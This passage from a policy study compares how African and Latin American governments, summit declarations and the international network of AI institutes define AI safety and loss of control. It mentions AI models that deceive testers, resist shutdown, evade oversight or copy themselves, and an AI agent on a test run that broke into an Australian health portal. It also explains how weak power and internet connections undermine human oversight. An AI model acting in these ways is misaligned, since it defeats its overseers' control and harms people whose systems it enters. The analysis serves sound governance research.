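The first part of the pathway is a model risk, which a developer could look for in a laboratory. The other two parts are close to what Orembo means by relational risk, and laboratory tests would miss them unless the tests included Kenyan conditions. Intent does not matter at any step. If a criminal had sent the agent, the case would be misuse instead of risk from the system itself, but the result would be the same. The taxonomy therefore does not require a choice between "safety" and "security".

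Ireri and colleagues' scheme still leaves out much of what worries Orembo, who describes the harm from ordinary deployments as "slow violence". They deliberately exclude slow harm, so a thousand deaths spread over a decade would count as a social effect of AI, to be studied by other methods. The credit-scoring system would fail their test of suddenness, and probably their test of amplification too if simpler software could do the same job. They exclude these harms because money for testing is scarce and should go where the danger is greatest. That makes sense for choosing tests, but the scheme would be too narrow as a ministry's definition of AI safety because it would exclude the harms that citizens already complain about.

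The thresholds are also inconsistent, because the one for economic damage depends on the size of the country and the one for deaths does not. São Tomé has roughly 230,000 people, so a disaster there could kill one person in every 500 over several months and still fall short of "thousands". Ireri and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point and expect others to revise it. They also acknowledge that it covers dangers that AI makes worse but has no procedure for entirely new ones.

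Their most useful suggestion for loss of control is to study the links between a system and its supervisor using system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts map who can give the system instructions, what those people can see, and how a command to stop would reach the system. Then they ask what could break each link. In many African settings, a slow internet connection can prevent a supervisor from stopping an agent in time, and a power cut can disable the equipment that contains it or raises the alarm. Fewer than half of Africans have an electricity supply that works all or most of the time.

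Human oversight is the standard remedy in the official texts of other regions, such as the EU's stop button and the points of human review in India's Guidelines. These remedies work only if the supervisor is online, so people's ability to control an AI system depends partly on the local power grid. Losing control is therefore both a model risk and a deployment risk. Ireri and colleagues recommend systems that fail safely when nobody can reach them.

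Researchers could run such tests with free software, including a toolkit from Britain's AI Security Institute, but they would first need to add dropped connections and speakers who switch between languages to the tasks. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, because equipment that can run the largest open models costs roughly $40,000 to $300,000 second-hand. Ireri and colleagues want African governments to pay for local testing capacity and to write detailed evaluation requirements into their AI policies and laws. Kenya's unfinished policy and South Africa's redraft are the next opportunities to do that.

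## Definitions in Latin America

Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* each mean both safety and security, so Latin American officials, like Chinese officials writing about *anquan*, seldom have to choose between the two. They are usually clearer about whom they want to protect, which in most of the region's AI texts means people with legal rights, such as patients, job applicants, consumers and anyone whose data a company holds. This gives AI safety a stronger legal basis than it has in most African strategies, but it doesn't settle who should test the foreign models that people in the region use.

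### One word on two consecutive pages

In December 2025 Colombia's ICT ministry (MinTIC) issued guidelines on AI for public bodies, titled *Lineamientos de Seguridad y Privacidad de la Información para Sistemas de Inteligencia*. They include the sentence "La seguridad de los sistemas de IA se fortalece mediante prácticas responsables". *Seguridad* can mean "safety" or "security", so the sentence can be translated as saying that responsible practices strengthen either the safety of AI systems or their security.

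The sentence comes from a passage on threats to life, health, property and the environment, so "safety" is the right translation. But on the next page, the ministry calls an AI system *seguro* when it protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and there the right translation is "secure". The ministry drew on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that has separate headings for "safe" and "secure and resilient". The Spanish headings are "Seguro" and "Seguridad y resiliencia", which use the adjective and noun forms of the same word.

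International texts add to the confusion. Colombia adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2022, according to its national AI policy, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The OECD's "robustness, security and safety" appears in the policy as "robustez, seguridad y protección". If the translators kept the word order, *seguridad* means security and *protección* means safety, which is the reverse of UNESCO's usage. In the Spanish version of UNESCO's recommendation, *seguridad* refers to unwanted harm and *protección* to attacks.

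*Segurança* can also mean policing. Brazil's 2021 AI strategy has a chapter on *segurança pública*, which covers policing and crime. *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* (Bocchini, 2026) reports on a racial justice group's study of 183 AI proposals in five Brazilian state assemblies. Far more of the proposals dealt with public security and surveillance than with subjects such as education. A search for *segurança* in Brazilian documents will therefore turn up plans for facial recognition cameras, which rights groups regard as one of the dangers of AI.

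### Colombia: accidents in the definition, hackers in the plan

CONPES is a council of ministers that sets economic and social policy. Its AI policy of February 2025, CONPES 4144, lists 106 actions up to 2030 at an estimated cost of 479 billion pesos (roughly $115 million).

The council avoids the ambiguity of *seguridad*, which can mean either safety or security, by using *seguridad operacional*, the term Spanish-speaking aviation officials use for flight safety. It covers the harm that AI systems may do to users when the systems fail in operation. The examples are a self-driving car that injures a pedestrian, who is not a user of the car, and a wrong diagnosis that endangers a patient. This matches the engineering sense of safety, which does not involve an attacker.

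CONPES also devotes several pages to physical and mental harm. It cites a chess-playing robot that broke a seven-year-old boy's finger when he made his move before the machine was ready, and a security robot that mistook a swimming pool for solid ground and fell in. The council considers the damage so far minimal, but it wants the country to prepare for faults that could kill people, such as a self-driving vehicle going out of control.

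The action plan has two measures on physical and mental harm. The health ministry will review scientific studies on AI and mental health. The ICT ministry will update the rules for reporting AI-related "incidentes de seguridad digital", and each public body will monitor its own incidents. Neither measure requires anyone to investigate a dangerous robot or a misdiagnosis. The plan's other actions on *seguridad* cover digital threats, false information and the purchase of security products, and the armed forces' general command helps with some of these actions. The term *seguridad operacional* does not appear in the actions on risk.

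A Colombian hospital whose software misreads an X-ray might therefore not have to report the error. But if an AI agent broke into a Colombian health portal, as one did in Australia, the break-in would probably count as a reportable incident because outsiders had accessed files without permission.

The council does not explain the change of subject. The ICT ministry already had an information security model and incident procedures, and extending them was easier than creating a system for AI accidents. If that is why the subject changed, existing institutions shaped the plan more than the definition did. The entire objective on risk accounts for 1.6% of the estimated cost, while infrastructure and adoption account for 92%.

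The council did notice one gap in existing law that doesn't involve attackers. An AI system acting on its own may breach someone's privacy without any person intending it. Colombia's 2012 data protection law assumes that people take an active part in how others handle their data, so after such a breach it could be unclear who gave permission and who is liable. To address this, the plan includes a comparative study of how to update the law.

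MinTIC went further in its guidelines ten months later. It names loss of effective control and alignment problems as systemic risks, but adds that the main threat is deploying AI without safeguards and human oversight, rather than the technology itself. It tells public bodies to monitor systems in real time and ensure that people can intervene or shut a system down safely. It also advises giving each user and program only the access it needs. This standard defence against hackers would also limit what a misbehaving agent could reach. The guidelines are for public bodies and their suppliers, and do not require foreign developers to show how their models behave.

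### Brazil: a bill built on rights

Brazil's national AI plan for 2024–2028 is mainly an investment programme. Under half a percent of its money is for regulation and governance, according to slides by Siqueira of the science ministry. One of its aims is to build advanced language models in Portuguese from national data and so strengthen Brazil's sovereignty in AI (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, 2024). In the list of actions on gov.br, *segurança* refers to information security in the public sector.

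Most of Brazil's debate about AI risk has been about bill 2338/2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A Chamber committee then held 12 public hearings, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said the rapporteur was still drafting his report and a vote depended on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

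The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. Vilela describes four levels, from excessive to low. The bill would ban excessive-risk systems, such as weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes. High-risk systems, in fields such as health and security, would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, security and human oversight. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate supervision.

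Senators debated the two highest risk categories mainly in terms of rights and police powers. A rapporteur's report from the Senado Federal describes one amendment to stop classifying real-time biometric identification in public places as an excessive risk. Another would have removed AI systems used in courts from the high-risk category if people supervised them. The ban on autonomous weapons concerns human control, but it covers machines deliberately built to act alone, not systems that escape their operators.

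The Senate's version of Brazil's AI bill defines systemic risk as harmful effects of general-purpose and generative systems that significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights. Developers would have to test systems with that kind of risk for reasonably foreseeable dangers before selling them, and document any dangers they could not remove. Intent would not matter much, because the bill's principles cover systemic risks from both intended and unintended uses, as the industry federation FIEMG (2025) notes.

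This would be the region's closest equivalent to a duty to test frontier models, but developers would do the testing themselves, and the Senate excluded research, testing and development work on systems not yet on the market. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian portal was on a test run, so a similar agent could fall outside the Brazilian law even if it broke into a computer in Brazil.

As introduced in 2023, the bill required companies to report "graves incidentes de segurança". Its examples included danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure and serious violations of fundamental rights, whatever the cause. But a translator would probably write "serious security incidents", which suggests hacking.

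Political bargaining also changed which risks the bill covers. Brasil de Fato reported that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed passages on the integrity of information as part of a deal between the government and the opposition to get the bill through a Senate committee in December 2024. Disinformation stopped being a criterion for high risk because senators disagreed about regulating speech, not because they had agreed on a definition of *segurança*.

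Brazilian legislators also treat AI as a consumer protection issue. In June 2026 a congressional committee approved a separate bill that would give consumers the right to have a human review automated decisions and to have their data deleted, and would require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). These rules would help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software, but would do little about harm to people who never dealt with the company using the AI.

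### Chile, Peru and Uruguay

Chile updated its national AI policy in 2024, following UNESCO's recommendation closely and giving governance and ethics a larger place. The same year, its government sent Congress an AI bill, and the lower house passed a version in 2025. According to MinTIC, which compared AI rules across the region, the bill sets out four categories of risk and a set of ethical principles that include human oversight and *seguridad técnica*. The bill uses this one term, which is close to the EU's "technical robustness and safety", for both unexpected faults and outsiders' attempts to alter a system. The bill's main purpose is to protect fundamental rights, and the new data protection agency would enforce it.

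Peru was among the first countries in the region to pass a law on AI, in 2023. The law is meant to promote AI for economic and social development. Its first principle is "estándares de seguridad basados en riesgos", which can mean either risk-based safety standards or risk-based security standards. The law connects these standards with a trustworthy environment for using and developing AI, but does not specify what they protect against. The government's regulation of September 2025 is more specific. It prohibits some uses, such as deceptive manipulation and social scoring, and sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. These rules are about rights, but the office that oversees them, the digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office, has most of its technical experience in cybersecurity and also runs the national digital security centre.

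Agesic, Uruguay's digital government agency, leads on AI policy and houses the national team that responds to cyber incidents. In its 2019 strategy for AI in government, *seguridad* meant that systems should follow basic information security principles from the design stage. The 2024–2030 strategy also covers AI outside government and puts more weight on human rights and democracy. Uruguay signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2025, which commits it to the same emphasis internationally.

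### Argentina and Mexico

In Argentina, the most prominent official use of *seguridad* with AI has concerned policing. In July 2024, the security ministry created a unit for "artificial intelligence applied to security". Its tasks include analysing past crimes with machine learning to predict future ones, monitoring social media and identifying wanted people by their faces. The ministry treats crime prediction as a way to keep the public safe, whereas Brazil's senators put it on their list of excessive risks.

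The two policies may overlap less than they seem to, because the Brazilian ban covers predictions about individuals, and a map of likely burglaries need not name anyone. But there is still a real dispute, because the Argentine ministry fears criminals, while the Brazilian senators also fear what the state might do to people it suspects. Argentina's data protection agency has worked on transparency and privacy in AI, so the security ministry's view is not the only official one.

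Mexico had no general AI law at the end of 2025. The proposal that MinTIC summarises would regulate the ethics of AI and robotics, protect human rights and fairness, and create a regulatory council. It has no detailed risk classification, so the council would have to decide which systems need testing.

### The Santiago declaration and its successors

Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Santiago in October 2023, with support from UNESCO and the development bank CAF, and adopted a declaration on ethical AI that included safety as one of many principles. They committed themselves to human rights and to technology that reflects the region's languages and cultures, and agreed to work towards a regional council on AI. About a week later Chile, the host, also signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, which was about frontier models. That declaration gave a quite different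 account of the main danger.

Ministers met again in Montevideo in 2024 and in Santo Domingo in 2025, and added a roadmap for applying the principles. A separate meeting in Cartagena in August 2024 produced another declaration, on governance, education and developing the region's AI industry. None of the declarations is binding or gives a regional body the job of testing models.

### Who would test an imported model?

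In July 2026 the international network of AI institutes had no Latin American members. Brazil's national plan proposed a centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, which could do some of the same work. But neither the plan nor the other national texts described here provides for an institute that, like Britain's, mainly studies frontier systems.

One reason may be that the region has more experience with regulation than with AI research. CONPES reproduces scores from several international rankings for 2023. In one, Colombia scored about 75 out of 100 for governance but 35 for its technology sector, and in another it scored 1.3 out of 100 for research and development. In a Latin American index, Brazil scored 88 for governance and 47 for research and adoption. Chile scored 74 for research and adoption, so a shortage of researchers explains less there. Bargaining power probably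 matters too. The leading developers are in the United States and China, and a small country has little to offer them in return for early access to a model.

The work nearest to an institute's is scattered among existing offices.

| | Main meaning of AI safety in official texts | Office closest to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Fundamental rights, with some consumer protection | Data protection authority |
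| Chile | Fundamental rights, plus technical safety | Data protection agency, under the bill |
| Colombia | Accidents in the definition, cybersecurity in the actions | ICT ministry |
| Peru | Fundamental rights and cybersecurity | Digital government secretariat |
| Uruguay | Information security, later human rights | Agesic |
| Argentina | Public security | Data protection agency, for privacy |
| Mexico | Ethics and human rights, in a proposal | A council, if Congress creates it |

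The best argument for a rights-based definition is that existing institutions can act on it now. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, then lifted the order some weeks later after the company agreed to changes. The ANPD acted under the general data protection law and did not need an AI act. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical care. It found no violation of due process but called for guidance on how judges should use such tools.

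The harms are also already happening, so a government with little money has good reason to address them first. CONPES cites an industry estimate that deepfake fraud in Colombia had grown by 433% by early 2024, and another estimate that about 95% of deepfakes online are sexual content made without consent.

The objection is that a rights violation usually requires a victim, or at least someone affected by a particular decision. A model that deceives its testers or resists shutdown in a California laboratory has not yet violated any Colombian's rights, and no Colombian regulator would hear about it. MinTIC acknowledges part of the problem, warning in its guidelines that developers may measure risk differently from the organisations that deploy their systems, and may not disclose how. The ministry responds that everyone involved shares responsibility for managing the risk. In practice, a town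 hall that buys a chatbot can't examine the underlying model, and the guidelines do not name anyone to do it for the town.

Relying on foreign institutes is reasonable for some risks. Britain's tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon should be nearly as useful in Bogotá as in London if the results are public. As in Africa, foreign tests are less useful for local languages, such as Guaraní or Quechua, and for agents running on a ministry's old software.

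The objection is stronger against the current division of work than against the definition, because a government can protect fundamental rights and also make developers assess systemic risk, as the EU's AI Act does. Brazil's bill already requires testing. The Chamber could close much of the gap by extending that requirement to models before they reach the market, and by giving ANPD or another named body the staff and authority to check the results.

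## Comparisons across many strategies and in joint declarations

Comparing many countries' documents helps show which differences are typical and which are peculiar to a single text. Several research teams have compared dozens or hundreds of AI policy documents, mostly by scoring each one on a fixed list of themes. Governments have also written joint declarations at four AI summits since 2023. The studies are a good guide to governments' economic priorities but a poor guide to their views on loss of control. The declarations are more useful on that subject because they are short enough to compare line by line.

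### Clusters and blocs

Commentators often sort AI policy into an American camp that favours innovation, a European one that favours regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Antoine and Chalmers tested this division on 56 countries in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026). They scored each country's most recent flagship strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They did not rely on keywords, so two governments could score alike while using different vocabulary. Grouping countries with similar patterns of scores produced four clusters.

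| Main emphasis | Some of the members |
|---|---|
| Ethics and regulation (the largest cluster) | Canada, France, Germany, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth, with climate and data | United States, Australia, Britain, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia, Italy, Sweden |
| The economy and public services | China, Argentina, India, Japan, Peru, Singapore |
| Little on any of the eight themes | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

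The three camps do not appear. EU members are spread over all four clusters, and China shares one with India and Japan.

A government's cluster also doesn't indicate how it defines AI safety. Japan and South Korea have similarly broad formal definitions but are in different clusters. Japan shares a cluster with China, which has no settled definition. This is unsurprising, since none of the eight themes is safety or security.

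An earlier content analysis of 31 strategies, more than half of them from 2019, came closer to finding blocs. The researchers read the strategies and identified thirteen functions that governments proposed to perform, which they grouped into development, control and promotion. They checked the result with topic modelling, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together. East Asian and post-Soviet governments put most weight on development, EU members on control, and the United States, Britain and Ireland on promotion. The thirteen functions included national security, which featured in eight strategies, but not safety.

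*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) also found clusters that match established models of governance. Ethical or responsible AI was an objective in 85% of the strategies it covered, and national security was an objective in 45%. Whether a study finds blocs seems to depend on which strategies and themes it compares. The 31-strategy study, for example, left out Argentina, Brazil and Italy because the researchers could not find those countries' strategies in English.

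A government may also write one thing in a public strategy and do another. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, groups Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with China, Russia and Iran as autocracies that are integrating AI with military and surveillance capabilities. Antoine and Chalmers put Saudi Arabia in a cluster with Germany. Both groupings could be right if Saudi Arabia's strategy resembles Germany's but its surveillance systems resemble China's.

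Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that a country's position depends partly on which document they treat as representative. They used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and say a shorter set of legislative recommendations from March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, go further. They warn that without data on what countries are able to do, claims about their approach to governance risk becoming "superficial policy-text comparisons". They therefore classify countries on two dimensions. One is capability, which they measure through infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. The other is orientation, which they judge from strategies, draft laws, budget priorities and patterns of international cooperation. This gives them four types:

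- Development-first countries, including most members of the African Union, direct AI towards development goals.
- Rule-balancing countries, such as the members of ASEAN in Southeast Asia, adopt outside rules on safety and compliance.
- Sovereignty-shaping countries want autonomy in technology and regulation. The examples are India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.
- External-embedding countries, such as Pacific and Caribbean island states, work mainly through regional and international bodies.

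Antoine and Chalmers place the four sovereignty-shaping countries in four different clusters, so the two studies are measuring different things. Capability matters a great deal for AI safety, because a government without computing power or specialist staff can't test a frontier model, however broadly it defines safety. But Cai and Guan's scheme includes safety mainly as a set of rules that a country takes from abroad, which leaves little room for a government that develops its own idea of safety, as India's committee tried to do.

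### Has anyone counted loss of control?

Researchers do not seem to have published a count of how many national strategies mention loss of control or catastrophic risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have done the closest work, mapping over 1,000 laws, standards and other documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

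In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a model scored each document from 1 to 3 on 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that attacks on AI systems, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency were among the risks covered by the most documents. The fewest documents covered AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. One of the 24 risk categories, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, is close to loss of control. It is in neither group, so it ranks in the middle, below attacks and lack of capability or robustness.

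That modest finding applies mainly to the United States, because most of the documents are American, written in English, and proposed at federal level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* page warns against treating them as representative of the world. The model also tended to count a risk as covered whenever a text contained general language about governance. It misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the team advises against using that result, although the category ranked near the top.

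Other studies record mentions of any length. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by American state committees on AI with the research literature and counts any risk that a committee mentions, "regardless of detail or emphasis". This method includes passing references to loss of control that a stricter one would miss, but it gives one sentence the same weight as a chapter.

A mention of a topic may not show whether a government supports or opposes it. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* notes that some plans include the use of AI for weapons while others condemn AI-enabled war. A simple tally would put both under "military AI". Categories can also be too broad. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) puts national security and law and order under one heading, so police facial recognition and defence against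 foreign hackers would presumably count as the same goal.

### An invented example

Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, publish AI strategies. Arden's strategy uses the word "safety" twenty times: nine times about road traffic, six about children online, three about food inspection and two about factory robots. Nothing in the strategy is about AI systems that act outside human oversight.

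The word "safety" appears twice in Belmar's strategy, once in a heading and once in a sentence that creates an AI Safety Office. The office will have 30 staff. It will test frontier models for attempts to evade human control and will be able to stop their release.

| Method | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the word "safety" | 20 | 2 |
| Any mention of loss of control | No | Yes |
| Score from 1 to 3 on loss of control | 1 | Probably 2 |
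| Provisions that set up testing | 0 | 1 |

Measured by word count, Arden cares ten times as much about safety as Belmar. Recording any mention of loss of control puts Belmar ahead, but Belmar would have got the same credit for saying that some people worry about it. On the three-point score, Belmar's single sentence is too short to earn a 3, while a third country could earn one with several paragraphs of concern and no office.

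If Belmar's officials wrote in Spanish, a translator might choose "security" both times, and the count would fall to zero.

Counting provisions gives the most sensible answer here. It still can't show whether Belmar's parliament ever paid for the 30 staff.

### Counting duties instead of words

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies a method of this kind to twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of frontier models but have some influence over how people use them. The team read the primary texts and recorded each provision in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding.

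Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only five had more than one provision in every area. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. South Korea's Act requires the largest developers to assess and reduce risks, but Schwab and colleagues treat that as a separate area from evaluation. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models had no power to act on what they found.

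Prohibitions covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A law against certain uses suits misuse, because there is a person to punish, but it doesn't help much with a model that can copy itself and hasn't yet done so.

The study also bears on whether definitions steer policy. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the existing definitions were mostly in guidance and strategies. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Most of the enforceable work therefore went to existing agencies under laws written for other purposes, much as Colombia's ICT ministry extended its cyber incident rules to AI. Because the study covers definitions of general-purpose AI rather than of safety, the parallel with safety definitions is only suggestive. The figures date from 30 July 2026, before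 Australia announced its plans for binding rules.

Reading individual provisions also undermines some of the broader classifications. Cai and Guan call most African Union members development-first, but Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations on providers in the sample.

### Four summits

Every signatory to a joint declaration accepts the same words, which avoids one problem of comparing national texts. However, those words do not show what each government would have written alone.

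In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments wrote that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the issues to address, and welcomed work on these in existing international bodies.

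The phrase about control later turned up in the non-binding preamble of the EU's AI Act.

Six months later the summit moved to Seoul, where leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, then signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It is the most specific of the summit texts. Ministers recognised that models might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. They planned to develop proposals, in time for the next summit, on when such risks become severe.

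The Paris statement of February 2025 does not include those thresholds or mention loss of control. The governments that signed it commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and promised to address AI's risks to the integrity of information. Otherwise they concentrated on access to AI, jobs, market concentration and the environment. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from the AI safety framing but were disappointed in other ways.

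About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross, a minister, gave the same reasons five months later in *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

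The American government gave no reasons, though its vice-president had attacked excessive regulation in a speech at the summit. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had apparently refused for opposite reasons, Britain because the text was too weak and the United States because it disliked regulation. Official statements support the British reason well, but the American one is an inference from the speech.

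New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has the longest list of signatories, with 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times.

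The declaration also lacks the content that a word count could miss. Its passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" notes that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better, but doesn't mention weapons, fraud, deception or human control. The passage already had its final wording in a draft dated 10 February in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) file, so delegates did not weaken it at the summit.

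| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 (ministers) | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure and bias | Bias and fairness | General terms only | General terms only | "Robust" AI as an aim |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Evading oversight, deception, self-copying | Absent | Absent |
| Misuse | Cyber, biotechnology, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons | False information | Absent |
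| Attack on the system | Absent | Adversarial attacks | General terms only | "Security in AI systems" |
| Deployment harm | Privacy, risks in areas such as housing and jobs | Energy use, digital divides | Jobs, market concentration, energy use | Energy use, unequal access |
| China, US and Britain | All three signed | US and Britain signed | China signed | All three signed |

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley that accepted the warning about loss of control in 2023, 26 (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) also endorsed the 2026 New Delhi text, which leaves it out. A larger group may be able to agree on less, but the addition of more countries therefore can't fully explain why the warning was dropped.

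The host's agenda probably matters more. Britain called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, while France chose "Action" and India "Impact". India had signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, and its own Guidelines list loss of control as a risk, so the omission of that risk from the New Delhi text is weak evidence that Indian officials had stopped believing in it. The changed American attitude may also have made a text about risk harder to negotiate, but the Paris declaration didn't mention loss of control either, and the United States hadn't signed it.

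Britain's signing of the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris one, since the New Delhi text covers fewer of the hard questions on national security. Perhaps the government had decided that such declarations were not worth a quarrel with the host. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as non-binding and without concrete commitments.

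### The international network and its change of name

The most durable product of the early summits is a network of government testing bodies. It began at Bletchley with a smaller meeting on safety testing, attended by leading AI companies, ten countries and the EU, but not China. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (May 2024) declared that the same ten countries and the EU aimed to build an international network.

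The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the earlier statement in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join the network separately. The members' mission statement did not define AI safety, but it listed four areas of planned work: research into the risks of advanced AI, common methods of testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

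Membership has not changed since. China is outside the network, but it helped found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which 29 countries signed an agreement to create in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry described the organization's aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but this description does not specify what AI should be safe from.

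In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the older network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about trust, which the announcement calls vital to the adoption of AI.

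MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* points to a simpler explanation. Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, so "AI Safety Institutes" no longer described two of the most prominent members. The term still described the institutes of Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute only the month before. The members have not published their discussions, so it is uncertain who pressed for the change. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, says it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

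The new name describes a method, whereas the old one described a subject, if only vaguely. This helps because members can agree on measurement more easily than on what counts as dangerous, and the same techniques apply to biological weapons, biased lending and resistance to shutdown. The drawback is that a member can do excellent measurement without ever examining loss of control.

The network's first guidance under the new name fits this description. Members completed it around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, and Britain's AISI summarises it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, meant for outside evaluators, covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and keep records of the tests. In a separate paper for the network, France's INESIA recommends that evaluators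 with limited resources first identify which decision their work will inform, and for whom.

Members plan to work next on best practice for testing agents. These tests could look for attempts to evade oversight or for mistakes in processing invoices, and each government will choose which its institute works on.

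## Britain before and after its institute changed name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The organisation kept its staff, its place in the technology department and its initials (AISI), so the case shows better than most what a change of name does by itself. The minister responsible said that the institute's work did not focus on bias, but that it would still study risks from AI models themselves. Its research since then fits that description, although bias had already become a minor subject before the renaming. By the end of 2026 the prime minister was citing the Security Institute's advice on loss of control to argue for an international agreement on "AI safety".

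### The promise of 2023

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had created earlier in 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the new body a week before the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation", to the most extreme. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave humanity losing control of AI as an example of an extreme risk.

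The institute's formal mission was vaguer. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the institute existed to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Almost any risk could come as a surprise, so the mission excluded very little.

According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing. The department kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute therefore had no duty to promote the technology it was testing.

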